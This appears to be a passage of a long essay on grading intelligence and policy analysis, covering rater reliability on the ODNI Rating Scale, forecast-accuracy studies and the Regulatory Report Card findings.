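Mark Burgman, one of van Gelder's collaborators, prefers rules, such as requiring a report to be Excellent in logic and at least Good in everything else to earn Excellent overall. These rules are sensible in principle, but they can magnify small disagreements between raters. In a 2018 study, Marcoci and colleagues tried a system of minimum scores that gave each report an overall grade from 0 to 4. Report A would get 0 and report B would get 2, provided both reports' judgments were clear enough to earn at least "Conditioned" for accuracy. A report rated Excellent on everything gets 4, but the grade drops to 2 if a rater marks its treatment of uncertainty one level lower, as Good, and to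 0 if the rater marks it Fair.

The safest course is to keep the scores separate and set a minimum for logic. The Defense Intelligence Agency already gives its analysts a checklist that sorts the qualities of a good report into "critical", "required" and "when appropriate". It classes clear, logical argument as critical and freedom from typos as only required.

### Points for merits or deductions for faults

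Scoring with the Rating Scale is laborious because it awards points for merits. To score how well a report handles alternatives, a rater has to think of the plausible ones, work out what each assumes and implies, and check whether the report covers them. Van Gelder observes that this can be as much work as writing the report.

van Gelder (2019), in *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like*, describes the reverse, a "Flaws" method that grew out of a suggestion by a colleague, Ashley Barnett. A report starts with full marks and loses some for each fault, depending on how serious it is. The rater works from a list of common faults, such as misjudging a source's reliability, and records where each one occurs. A single fatal fault is enough to make the report Poor.

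A rater using this method on the Norland paragraph could go straight to "no choice", and the analyst would get a specific sentence to fix instead of a 0 for logic. Van Gelder expects the method to be quicker and less tiring. He thinks raters may find it easier to confirm a particular fault than to judge how far a report meets a general standard. Good writing might also sway them less.

Deducting points for faults favours reports with little content. An analyst could avoid most deductions by writing three cautious sentences. Omissions, such as a missing alternative, are also harder to point to than bad sentences, unless the list of faults includes them. A rater who stops at the first fatal fault can't tell the analyst how the report did on everything else. In 2019 the method was still at an early stage and covered only reasoning, one part of what ICD 203 requires.

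Looking for faults suits an editor deciding whether a draft needs more work, while rating reports on every standard suits an agency deciding what to teach next year. Bishop describes a combination of the two at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, where editors turned the Rating Scale into a checklist and labelled each correction with the standard it served. They began this to measure how much editing improved reports, then realised that analysts might accept a correction more readily if it came with a reason. Bishop gives no data on whether analysts did.

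Van Gelder argues that the guidance, at 26 pages, is too short for a novice, who would need a textbook to judge logic properly, and too long for an expert, who can spot what is wrong with a report without checking every item.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same report the same score. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, which here is good reasoning. If every rater just counted headings, their scores would be perfectly reliable but almost useless as a measure of reasoning. Unreliable scores have little validity either, because they depend on who read the report.

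The usual measure of reliability for scores like these is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Scores vary because some reports are better than others, and because raters disagree about the same report. In its simplest form, the ICC for a single rater is the share of the total variance that comes from the reports:

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reports}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reports}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}$$

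A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values near 0 mean almost none. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent.

Averaging the scores of several independent raters improves reliability because their disagreements partly cancel out. With *k* raters, the variance due to raters falls to one *k*th of its original size, while the variance due to reports stays the same. Putting that into the first formula gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

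$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reports}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reports}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}}/k} = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, call the choice between the several versions of the ICC complicated. The most important distinction for reading the studies below is whether a figure describes one rater or the average of several, because the same raters' reliability can look poor by the first measure and excellent by the second.

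### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

Nobody had published research on the Rating Scale's reliability before 2017. That year, researchers connected with SWARM, a University of Melbourne project on group reasoning, began to study it with funding from the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

In the larger of two studies, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) had 15 people score 64 reports. All the raters had marked essays before and had, or were working towards, a research degree in the arts or humanities. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems, each supplied with all the information needed to solve it. Their writers were testing SWARM's online platform and included its developers, junior intelligence analysts and people recruited through Facebook advertisements. The researchers dropped the standard on explaining a change of view because there were no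 earlier reports to compare with.

The raters trained for two hours. They scored sample reports in groups of three, agreed on the scores, and then discussed with the other groups why their interpretations differed. By the end they seemed to share an understanding of the scale. Each rater then scored all 64 reports alone over four days, in a different random order.

| Number of raters averaged | ICC in the study | Spearman–Brown prediction |
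|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | (starting point) |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.90 |

The formula predicts the results well. If the variance in single raters' scores is divided into 100 parts, 36.6 come from differences between the reports and 63.4 from the raters. With three raters, the 63.4 parts shrink to 21.1, and the formula gives 36.6 / (36.6 + 21.1), or about 0.63. With 15 raters, they shrink to about four.

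An ICC of 0.366 is low enough to matter in practice. If scores follow a normal curve, two raters who each read the same two randomly chosen reports would agree on which was better only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two separate panels of three would agree about 71% of the time, and two panels of 15 about 85%. The 95% confidence interval for a single rater is 0.268 to 0.495, and even the upper end is no better than fair.

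Marcoci and colleagues conclude that agencies need at least three raters per report and should treat one person's rating with extreme caution. Three is a reasonable minimum, but reliability with three raters only just reaches "good", with an interval from 0.416 to 0.800. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an agency would need six raters to reach 0.75 and 16 to reach 0.90, and few agencies could spare 16 people to grade one report.

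An easier way to improve reliability was to leave visual information out of the total, which raised the ICC for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, nearly as much as doubling the number of raters. Visual information was the only standard on which even the average of 15 raters was not highly reliable.

The researchers also checked whether the standards went together, using correlations between each standard and the rest of the scale:

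| Standard | Correlation with the rest |
|---|---|
| Logic | 0.53 |
| Information, assumption and judgment | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty | 0.46 |
| Sources | 0.41 |
| Relevance | 0.40 |
| Alternatives | 0.38 |
| Accuracy | 0.19 |
| Visual information | 0.09 |

Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items varies together, was 0.61 for the whole scale and 0.71 without the last two standards. Researchers usually regard 0.70 as acceptable. But Marcoci and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each report, so it compares 15 raters' opinions of the same text. A high value could mean only that generous raters were generous on every standard.

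The lack of agreement is a reason to leave visual information out of a total score, but it doesn't justify dropping the standard. The reports scored were mostly written solutions to reasoning puzzles, and a report on troop movements may well need a map.

### What training did

The raters in Marcoci and colleagues' 2018 study were postgraduate students from two London universities who were familiar with marking rubrics. In the first experiment, 41 students had about half an hour to read the Rating Scale and ask what its terms meant, then scored one or two reports each. In the second, 36 different students also spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on scores for a practice report, before each scored one new report alone. As in the Melbourne study, the problems were self-contained and the scale did not cover changes of view.

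The researchers combined the scores in two ways, by adding them up and by applying the system of minimum scores described earlier. They also compared the students' ratings with those of experts from the SWARM team, who had judged the same reports on a scale of 0 to 100 without using the Rating Scale.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, adding scores | 0.294 (−0.330 to 0.654) | 0.612 (−0.101 to 0.894) |
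| ICC, minimum scores | about 0 (−1.607 to 0.322) | 0.491 (−0.444 to 0.861) |
| Average gap between two raters' totals | 5.4 points of 24 | 4.1 points of 24 |
| Correlation with experts, adding scores | 0.293 | 0.614 |
| Correlation with experts, minimum scores | 0.262 | 0.512 |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the ICCs are for the average of three raters. A negative ICC amounts to no agreement. The first experiment covered 27 reports, but the ICCs for trained raters come from only ten, because some students didn't turn up, which left three other reports with two raters each.

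The results are compatible with training having a large effect or none. Estimated reliability and agreement with the experts were both twice as high with training, but the intervals for the ICC are very wide. With either way of combining scores, the trained and untrained intervals overlap considerably, and all four include zero.

These results are even harder to interpret because the researchers chose the reports for the second experiment that the untrained students had disagreed about most. Part of that disagreement was due to chance, so new raters would probably have agreed more on those reports even without training. It is therefore fairer to compare the results with 0.294, the figure for all 27 reports, than with the ICC of about zero for the chosen ones.

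More seriously, the students who had practised together also scored the same report. If a group had learned to read "Good" generously, its members would agree on their report's score, even though another group might have scored it much lower. Some of the 0.612 could therefore come from habits that each group picked up in 45 minutes. Mixing the groups would have tested whether all the students had learned to use the scale in the same way.

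The experts took no part in the practice, so the raters' closer match with them is some evidence that the raters had learned more than each other's habits. The experts were a reasonable standard but not an independent one, because they belonged to the team whose members had written the reports. The researchers also assumed the experts' expertise instead of testing it. The experts did agree with each other, with an ICC of 0.794 for three of them.

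Training seemed to improve the students' agreement most on uncertainty, alternatives, relevance and visual information. It did not help them agree on sources, logic or accuracy. The result for logic is discouraging, because logic is the standard on which a sensible scoring rule would require a minimum score.

Marcoci and colleagues also write that training made a negligible difference to people rating alone, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to 0.294 and 0.612 gives about 0.12 for one untrained rater and 0.34 for one trained rater. The second figure is close to the 0.366 from Melbourne. Both are poor, so even if training helps, neither study gives an agency a reason to rely on a single rater.

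### What the raters complained about

After scoring their 64 reports, the Melbourne raters filled in a questionnaire and spent three hours discussing the scale. Most were "fairly" or "somewhat" confident in their scores, but they had many complaints.

The most damaging problem was box-ticking. The scale gave marks for including a feature, whether or not it was any good. One rater thought it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". An analyst could label one paragraph "Assumptions" and the next "Judgments", put the wrong things in both, and still earn a respectable score. Van Gelder suspects that tired or bored raters are especially likely to check for signs of good analysis and miss its substance, because working out what a report really assumes takes effort.

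Other complaints concerned the standards themselves. Reports that did well at separating information from judgment usually did well on alternatives too, so one rater felt that the two standards overlapped. The sources standard combines sources, data and methods, so a rater has to give a single score even when a report describes its sources carefully but doesn't describe its methods. Van Gelder points out that the remedies for these faults conflict. Splitting the broad standards would make the scale longer, while merging the overlapping ones would make them broader.

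Raters also struggled to choose between Fair and Good, and nobody had told them how much each standard counted towards the total. One noticed that a report could score very well for a clear message without answering the question, even though the scale includes relevance. This is another consequence of adding up the scores.

Analysts could also lose marks for trying to explain a probability. According to one rater, a report that stated a probability with no explanation got Fair, but a report that included an explanation with a mistake in it was marked down. In the Norland case, an analyst who writes "likely" and stops could outscore one who writes "likely, because the last three bad harvests led to restrictions" and has miscounted the harvests. The mistake deserves a penalty, but the second analyst has given the reader something to check, and analysts will learn to say less if the first gets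 the higher score.

The correlation of 0.614 with expert opinion suggests that the scale measures something related to good reasoning, but the correlation is moderate, so scores may also reflect headings and polish. Riehle cites a 2023 argument by Thorburn, van Gelder and others that Rating Scale scores were not a valid measure of analytic rigour, which they defined as a mixture of qualities such as logic, objectivity and thoroughness. Neither study by Marcoci and colleagues tested whether high-scoring reports were more often right.

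### From students to intelligence officers

The raters in both studies were students or recent graduates, the problems were self-contained, and none of the reports was a classified intelligence product. ODNI's raters know the subject better and have more practice, but they grade reports on questions with no known answer, often without seeing the evidence the analyst had. Riehle, who has seen the training that raters receive, says it can't completely overcome differences in background, especially when the raters come from several agencies.

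Real reports may also be more alike than the 64 in the experiment, which varied a lot. Users of the platform had given 40 of them average marks ranging from 10 to 85 out of 100. Editors and managers have usually reviewed intelligence reports before anyone grades them, which removes many of the worst. If the variance between reports were half as large and the raters disagreed just as much as before, the ICC would fall from 0.37 to 0.22 for one rater and from 0.63 to 0.46 for three, even though the raters' skill had not changed.

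ODNI also combines scores differently from the experiments. Two ODNI raters reach a consensus, whereas the experiments averaged independent scores, a contrast van Gelder (2019) draws in *Where might better ratings come from*. Discussion can correct a plain mistake, such as a footnote that one rater overlooked. But if the junior rater defers to the senior one, the consensus is only one person's opinion, and the third rater, who sees the agreed score, may be reluctant to change it. Marcoci and colleagues did not test whether discussion makes scores more or less reliable than averaging.

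Van Gelder's group was also working on a method in which raters say which of two reports is better. Enough of these comparisons yield a score for every report. This removes a common source of disagreement, because a strict rater and a lenient one can agree on which report is better even if they would give different marks. The method would suit an agency that wants to choose its best reports of the year, but it would teach analysts little to hear that another report was better than theirs.

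When an agency averages scores from hundreds of reports to find out whether sourcing is weaker than logic, most of the random disagreement between raters cancels out. Disagreement matters much more when the agency holds up one report as an example to others, because that report may owe its high score partly to generous raters.

In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then in charge of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that scores there had improved steadily. Analysts may have been writing better reports, they may have learned which features earn marks, or the raters may have become more lenient. Averaging scores across raters does not remove a change that affects all of them. An agency could check for leniency by mixing some old reports, with the dates removed, into each new batch.

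If ODNI's first two raters score every report separately before they talk, as Riehle describes, ODNI can measure their reliability by keeping those original scores and comparing them. It may have done so already without publishing the results. Until it publishes such results, the best public estimates of how well intelligence officers agree are based on students marking puzzles.

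## Whether better-graded analysis is more accurate

Even if raters agreed perfectly about which reports are well reasoned, those reports could still be wrong as often as the rest. Marcoci and colleagues point out that the case for ICD 203 assumes that raters can apply the standards consistently, that high scores go with good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They addressed the first two assumptions in experiments with students and left the third for a later study, but nobody appears to have published one.

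One hint of a link comes from the historian Richard Immerman, who wrote in 2011 that a small set of studies seemed to show a correlation between outstanding tradecraft and accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues could not get access to them, so outsiders don't know how many reports the studies covered or who decided which judgments were accurate.

### What the agencies are betting on

Tetlock and Mellers say the agencies have placed a "massive institutional bet" on their own theory of good judgment. They were referring to the guidelines supervisors use to rate analysts, but the argument applies equally to grades for reports. If the theory is right, analysts whose supervisors rate their methods highly should later make more accurate judgments. The agencies had years of such ratings, perhaps the largest collection in the world, and lacked only the accuracy scores needed to test this.

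Tetlock and Mellers also suggest how the bet could fail. Supervisors may think an analyst reasons well because they agree with the analyst's conclusions, and a rater could make the same mistake about a report. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that tradecraft norms grew out of the ideas of respected insiders, who seldom turned them into testable hypotheses, and that some current practices may make analysis worse.

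Fingar told a conference in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed the agencies' analysis was improving. Mark Lowenthal and John Gentry, both critics of the reform, have raised doubts much like those of Tetlock and Mellers about whether this meant it was more accurate. The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin adds that there is no agreement on what analysts should be getting better at. They might try to predict correctly, to keep the government from being surprised, or to produce work that matters to policy. These aims can conflict. An analyst who reports every month that Norland will not restrict its grain exports will be right nearly every month but will give the government no warning when a ban comes.

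Lowenthal thinks analysis should provide wisdom and insight, while Fingar has described its purpose as reducing uncertainty so that officials make better decisions. Either aim is a good reason not to judge the standards by accuracy alone. But accuracy still needs checking, because a report that persuades a minister that something is 80% likely when it is really 30% likely has not usefully reduced the minister's uncertainty.

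### The Canadian record

Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are. The best-known exception is Alan Barnes's Canadian unit. Policy Options quotes one of its forecasts, that two countries were "very unlikely [1/10]" to start an offensive war within six months, which could be checked at the end of that period.

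In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 strategic intelligence forecasts from an intelligence unit's reports. Calibration was very good, and so was discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) welcomed the result but suggested that the questions might have been easy. A good score is easier to get when forecasting the weather in Phoenix than in St. Louis. Some 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead, and 96% less than a year. More than half earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analyst had given a probability of at most 10% to something that didn't happen or at least 90% to something that did. Experts had classed 55% of the questions as "harder",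 but they did so after the events, and Tetlock and Mellers asked what the questions were being compared with.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* replied with a larger study of 3,622 forecasts drawn from reports. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, though the analysts were underconfident. Skill was just as good on the reports' key judgments, which is evidence that easy filler had not raised the average. However, the researchers could score only the 2,013 forecasts whose wording they could turn into a probability. The other 44% may have included the vaguest writing, which a tradecraft reviewer would mark down.

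The Canadian work shows that an agency can track the accuracy of its forecasts, and that its analysts can forecast well. It can't show whether reports with better reasoning were more accurate. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), the open dataset from the first study, lists each forecast's difficulty, importance, time frame and outcome, and the analyst's experience, but nobody graded the reasoning.

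### American reports against a prediction market

The American record looks much worse, although researchers had to measure it less directly. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports, each giving the joint view of experts from several agencies. The reports stated likelihood in words, often loosely. In one invented example of the style, analysts "cannot rule out" that one group will confront another's militia. The researchers turned such passages into questions with deadlines and gave 71 of the questions precise definitions, such as 100 deaths within a week.

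Five experienced analysts read reports and estimated the probability each one implied. The researchers compared these estimates with prices on an internal prediction market, where intelligence officers bet points on the same questions. On average, the reports' probabilities were 42 percentage points away from what happened (counting an event as 100% and a non-event as 0%), and the market's were 30.

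| Probability the readers took from the report | Questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 4 |
| 20–40% | 29 | 1 |
| 40–60% | 22 | 2 |
| 60–80% | 24 | 8 |
| 80–100% | 5 | 3 |

Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered "0%" every time would have been off by 18 percentage points on average, which is more accurate than both the reports and the market. This shows how strongly the reports, as these analysts read them, overstated the chance that something would happen. Answering "0%" every time would also have been useless to a policymaker, which supports Marrin's point about competing aims.

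The precise questions may have been stricter than the reports' own claims, since "widespread fighting" need not mean 100 deaths in a week. That probably isn't the main reason for the errors, because they were just as large on the other 28 questions, which kept the reports' vague wording.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers may have been reporting their own opinions. They had given a personal forecast before opening each report, and these forecasts correlated at 0.52 with what they later said the report implied. The personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.194 against the market's 0.188, while the probabilities they took from the reports were less accurate, at 0.252. If individual analysts can match the market by guessing alone, the study is poor evidence for the wisdom of crowds.

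Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same events will correlate anyway. A person's own guesses about Toronto's monthly temperatures will resemble the figures they copy from a weather website, even if they copy them faithfully. One reader's opinions can't bias another reader's interpretation, so Lehner and Stastny used the correlation between the two, 0.26, as a baseline. When both came from the same reader, the correlation was 0.43. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that personal opinion accounted for about 12% of the variation in what readers took from the reports.

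That is a good answer to the charge that the readers merely repeated themselves, but Mandel is still right that the market's advantage over a lone analyst is unproven. The most useful figure for testing the tradecraft standards is that on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations of the report differed by 50 points or more. Nobody can judge a report's accuracy if its readers disagree that much about what it predicted.

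Reading the reports did not reliably improve the analysts' own forecasts, which got better 113 times and worse 91 times. But in 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's conclusion, and 32 of those changes were improvements. Stastny and Lehner think these readers learned something from the report's explanation of causes and used it to reject the forecast. If they are right, this is a good argument for well-explained reports, but so few of the events happened that lowering an estimate usually made it more accurate, which may explain part of the result.

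### Rewarding good process

The Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments offer much better data, because volunteers made numerical forecasts on questions with clear answers. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people over two years. Some people were consistently more accurate than others, so a grade could in principle predict accuracy. The better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability and more political knowledge, and to be more open-minded. Training in probabilistic reasoning and working in teams were also associated with accuracy, which gives some support to the idea that better methods lead to better forecasts.

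*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports an experiment from the tournament's fourth year, in which Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be judged on process, on outcomes or on an equal mix of the two. Everyone took the same 90-minute course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before.

Half of the process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, about eleven trained forecasters rated each rationale, the written reasons behind a forecast, on how well it applied the course and how useful it was. This process grade is more careful than most agencies could manage.

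| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2, lower is better) | How often a rationale led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |

This version of the Brier score adds up the errors on all possible answers, so on yes-or-no questions it is twice the one used earlier. The process group was the least accurate, and it fell further behind as the season went on. Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. People judged on outcomes seem to have learned something from their results that the guidelines didn't contain.

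The process group did write more persuasive rationales. When readers changed their forecasts in response to a rationale, the change was an improvement 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. An agency whose reports inform other people's decisions might reasonably accept slightly less accurate analysts in exchange for more persuasive ones, although the group judged on both process and accuracy got most of each benefit.

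The comparison is not entirely fair to the people judged on process. Those judged on outcomes received an accuracy score each time a question closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but didn't get a detailed breakdown of its accuracy until the season ended. Better feedback may therefore explain some of the gap, and an agency could give its analysts that feedback without judging them on it. Intelligence analysts also seldom get 137 clearly resolved questions in ten months, so they would have less to learn from.

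### Do good rationales go with good forecasts?

The same experiment may have produced the closest thing to a test of the assumption. Raters who knew nothing about the writers' accuracy gave 105,216 ratings to 9,812 rationales. *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, the appendix to the study, reports a correlation of −0.27 between a forecaster's average rating and Brier score, so forecasters who wrote better-rated rationales tended to be more accurate.

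The reported statistics imply a sample of about 580 forecasters, so the link between ratings and accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance. But ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy (0.27 squared), and teamwork may explain part of that, since people in teams forecast better and received higher ratings. The raters also judged short notes on single questions, partly by how useful they found them, rather than scoring finished reports against ICD 203.

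A second result from the appendix should worry anyone who manages analysts by their grades. Judging people on process raised their ratings, largely because they wrote longer rationales and reported using more of the taught concepts, but they were less accurate. A grade can therefore predict accuracy across a group even when rewarding the grade doesn't make people more accurate. Longer rationales may be a sign of careful thought, but a much weaker one when people are rewarded for length.

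Other researchers have looked for particular features of rationales that go with accuracy. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyse text from several tournaments, whose forecasters ranged from casual online workers to superforecasters. Three features stood out among the best:

- They weighed competing points of view against each other, which psychologists call dialectical complexity. Its opposite is piling up reasons on one side. Karvetski and colleagues describe the difference as more "howevers" and fewer "moreovers".
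- They used comparison classes, meaning sets of similar cases that show how often something happens. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted when the last such launch had taken place. The second approach is the one that went with accuracy.
- They wrote more about the past.

Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's rationales more like those of the best forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Zong and colleagues, which found that better forecasters on a public website also used more tentative language and quoted more from outside sources.

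Some of this is encouraging for ICD 203. Weighing opposing views is close to what the standards on alternatives and logic require, and quoting sources is at least related to the sourcing standard. But none of the nine standards requires analysts to say how often similar events have happened, so a report could earn full marks without mentioning how many of Norland's past bad harvests led to export limits. Adding this requirement would be a sensible first step if ODNI wanted its grades to predict accuracy.

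Grading reports on these features could still lead to the box-ticking that raters saw in the Rating Scale.

### How unreliable grades hide a link

Suppose that better reasoning really does go with accuracy in intelligence reports, and that the true correlation is 0.3, slightly more than the forecasting experiment found. A study would observe a weaker one, because raters' disagreements add noise to the grades. The standard formula is

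$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability of grades} \times \text{reliability of accuracy scores}}$$

The calculations below treat the accuracy scores as perfectly reliable for now and use the reliability of the grades from the Melbourne experiment with 64 reports. The last column of the table gives the number of reports a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the link with a two-sided 5% test.

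| Who grades each report | Reliability | Observed correlation | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect rater | 1 | 0.30 | 85 |
| Three raters, averaged | 0.608 | 0.23 | 141 |
| One rater | 0.366 | 0.18 | 236 |

An agency that had one person grade 50 reports would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding the link. If it missed the link because the study was too small, it might wrongly conclude that tradecraft has nothing to do with accuracy.

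### A study that could settle it

Nobody knows the true correlation, so it would be safer to plan for an observed one of 0.2. The number of reports required is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.960 + 0.842}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.2)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 194$$

where 1.960 replaces 1.645 because the test is two-sided. With three raters per report, that means 582 gradings. The Melbourne raters got through 16 reports a day, so the grading would take about 36 working days, spread over several people. Classified reports may take longer, but the cost would still be small for an intelligence agency.

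The raters should work separately and grade each report before its forecasts resolve, so that hindsight can't influence the grades. Other staff, who never see the grades, would turn each report's judgments into questions that pass what Tetlock and Mellers call the clairvoyance test, meaning that a person who could see the future could answer them without asking what they mean. "Will Norland restrict grain exports?" fails the test, while "Will Norland's government put a ban, quota or new tax on wheat exports before 1 July?" comes much closer to passing.

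Someone must then attach a probability to each judgment. Asking outside readers, as Stastny and Lehner did, adds noise because readers interpret the same judgment differently. It would be better for analysts to privately record their own probabilities when they finish the report, and for researchers to use readers' estimates as a second measure of what the report conveyed. Judgments too vague to become questions should stay in the results as a separate count. Dropping them would remove many of the worst-graded passages and make the remaining reports look more alike.

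Differences in question difficulty could also hide the link between grades and accuracy. Agencies may give their hardest questions to their most careful analysts, whose reports would then earn high grades but be wrong more often. The study should therefore compare each forecast with a benchmark on the same question, such as a prediction market's price on the day the report came out.

The assumption of perfectly reliable accuracy scores is the weakest part of the calculation. Luck alone gives the Brier score of a calibrated 80% judgment a standard deviation of 0.24. Suppose the underlying accuracy of reports has a standard deviation of 0.05 and each report contains five independent judgments. The reliability of a report's accuracy score is then only about 0.18. Even with three raters, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.10, and the study would need about 800 reports to detect it.

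So 194 reports would be enough only if accuracy scores varied much less than this, or if the true link were much stronger. The benchmark would help reduce the variation, because an event that surprises everybody makes both the report and the market less accurate. ODNI already grades hundreds of reports, and the Canadian researchers collected more than 3,600 forecasts, so even the larger study is feasible.

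If well-graded reports prove more accurate, the reason may be that able analysts both write and forecast better. To find out whether following the standards improves accuracy, an agency would have to randomly choose some drafts for revision against ICD 203, leave the others unchanged, and then ask all the analysts for their probabilities again.

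## Grading policy analysis

An intelligence report on Norland stops at a judgment about what Norland's government will probably do. Policy analysis compares the ways another government could respond and recommends one.

Suppose Sudmark, a fictional neighbour, buys most of its grain from Norland. Sudmark's agriculture ministry estimates a 70% chance of export restrictions and compares three options. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. The expected total is the cost now plus 70% of the loss.

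| Option | Cost now | Loss if Norland restricts exports | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 500 | 350 |
| Sign contracts with other exporters | 60 | 300 | 270 |
| Build a grain reserve | 200 | 150 | 305 |

The contracts are the cheapest option at any probability between 30% and 93%, so an intelligence judgment of "likely" (55–80%) is precise enough for this decision.

But taxpayers pay the cost now, while most of the loss falls on poor households through higher bread prices. If ministers count each dollar of that loss twice, the totals become 700, 480 and 410, and the reserve is best across the whole range of probabilities that "likely" covers. The choice depends on how much weight ministers should give poor households, and no later event can show which weight was right.

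The ministry will also never see the results of the options it rejects. If it builds the reserve and Norland restricts exports, the ministry can measure the loss of 150 but can only estimate what the loss would have been with the contracts. The usual reasons for judging analysis by its process are therefore stronger for policy analysis.

The "do nothing" row is the baseline, an estimate of what would happen without the policy. An analyst who treated the restrictions as certain would get totals of 500, 360 and 350 and recommend the reserve for the wrong reason.

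### The American rules

Governments grade policy analysis most systematically when it supports new regulations. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires federal agencies to write a regulatory impact analysis for their most important rules, mainly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. The agency must identify the problem, compare alternatives and assess benefits and costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the analysis.

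Circular A-4 is the budget office's guidance on method. Dooling and Hickman (2025), in *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations*, explain that agencies should generally consider at least three alternatives, such as different degrees of strictness or different deadlines. When agencies count benefits and costs, they should leave out transfers, which move money between groups without changing the total. For example, a subsidy that takes $50 million from taxpayers and gives it to bakers counts as neither a benefit nor a cost.

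The 2003 version of the circular is in force. The budget office issued a revised version in November 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the old one, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* recounts. President Trump had ordered the reversal. The revised version had given more weight to the benefits of rules, according to E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*. Some recent articles, including Dooling and Hickman's, quote the 2023 text.

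One reason is the discount rate, which converts future benefits into today's money. The 2003 circular uses rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2%. A benefit of $100 million in 50 years is worth about $37 million today at 2%, $23 million at 3% and $3 million at 7%. Two agencies could reason equally well and reach opposite recommendations because they worked under different circulars.

OIRA can return a rule to the agency if the analysis is poor, but it does not publish a score.

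### What the Regulatory Report Card found

Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research centre that generally favours free markets, did publish scores in their Regulatory Report Card. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig, 2016) reports the results for 130 rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. These were all the executive agencies' economically significant rules that imposed requirements or prohibitions, and they made up less than 1% of the rules proposed in those years.

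Two trained scorers read each analysis and scored it from 0 to 5 on each criterion, with written reasons. A 1 meant a perfunctory statement, a 3 meant reasonably thorough analysis of some aspects, and a 5 meant complete analysis with at least one example of best practice. The scorers judged the analysis, not the merits of the rule. An agency with a low score faced no penalty, although Mercatus scholars often sent it public comments on how to improve the analysis.

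| What the scorers looked for | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a problem and its cause | 2.2 | 5 |
| A range of alternatives and their effects | 2.7 | 5 |
| Benefits, and evidence that the rule would produce them | 3.2 | 5 |
| Costs | 2.6 | 5 |
| An explanation of how the analysis affected decisions | 2.3 | 5 |
| An explanation of the part that net benefits played | 2.4 | 5 |
| Plans to measure the results later | 2.8 | 10 |
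| Openness: access, data, models and clarity | 12.8 | 20 |

The last two rows cover only 108 rules because the project stopped scoring those criteria after 2012. The first four rows make up the score for quality of analysis, which averaged 10.7 out of 20, with a high of 18.

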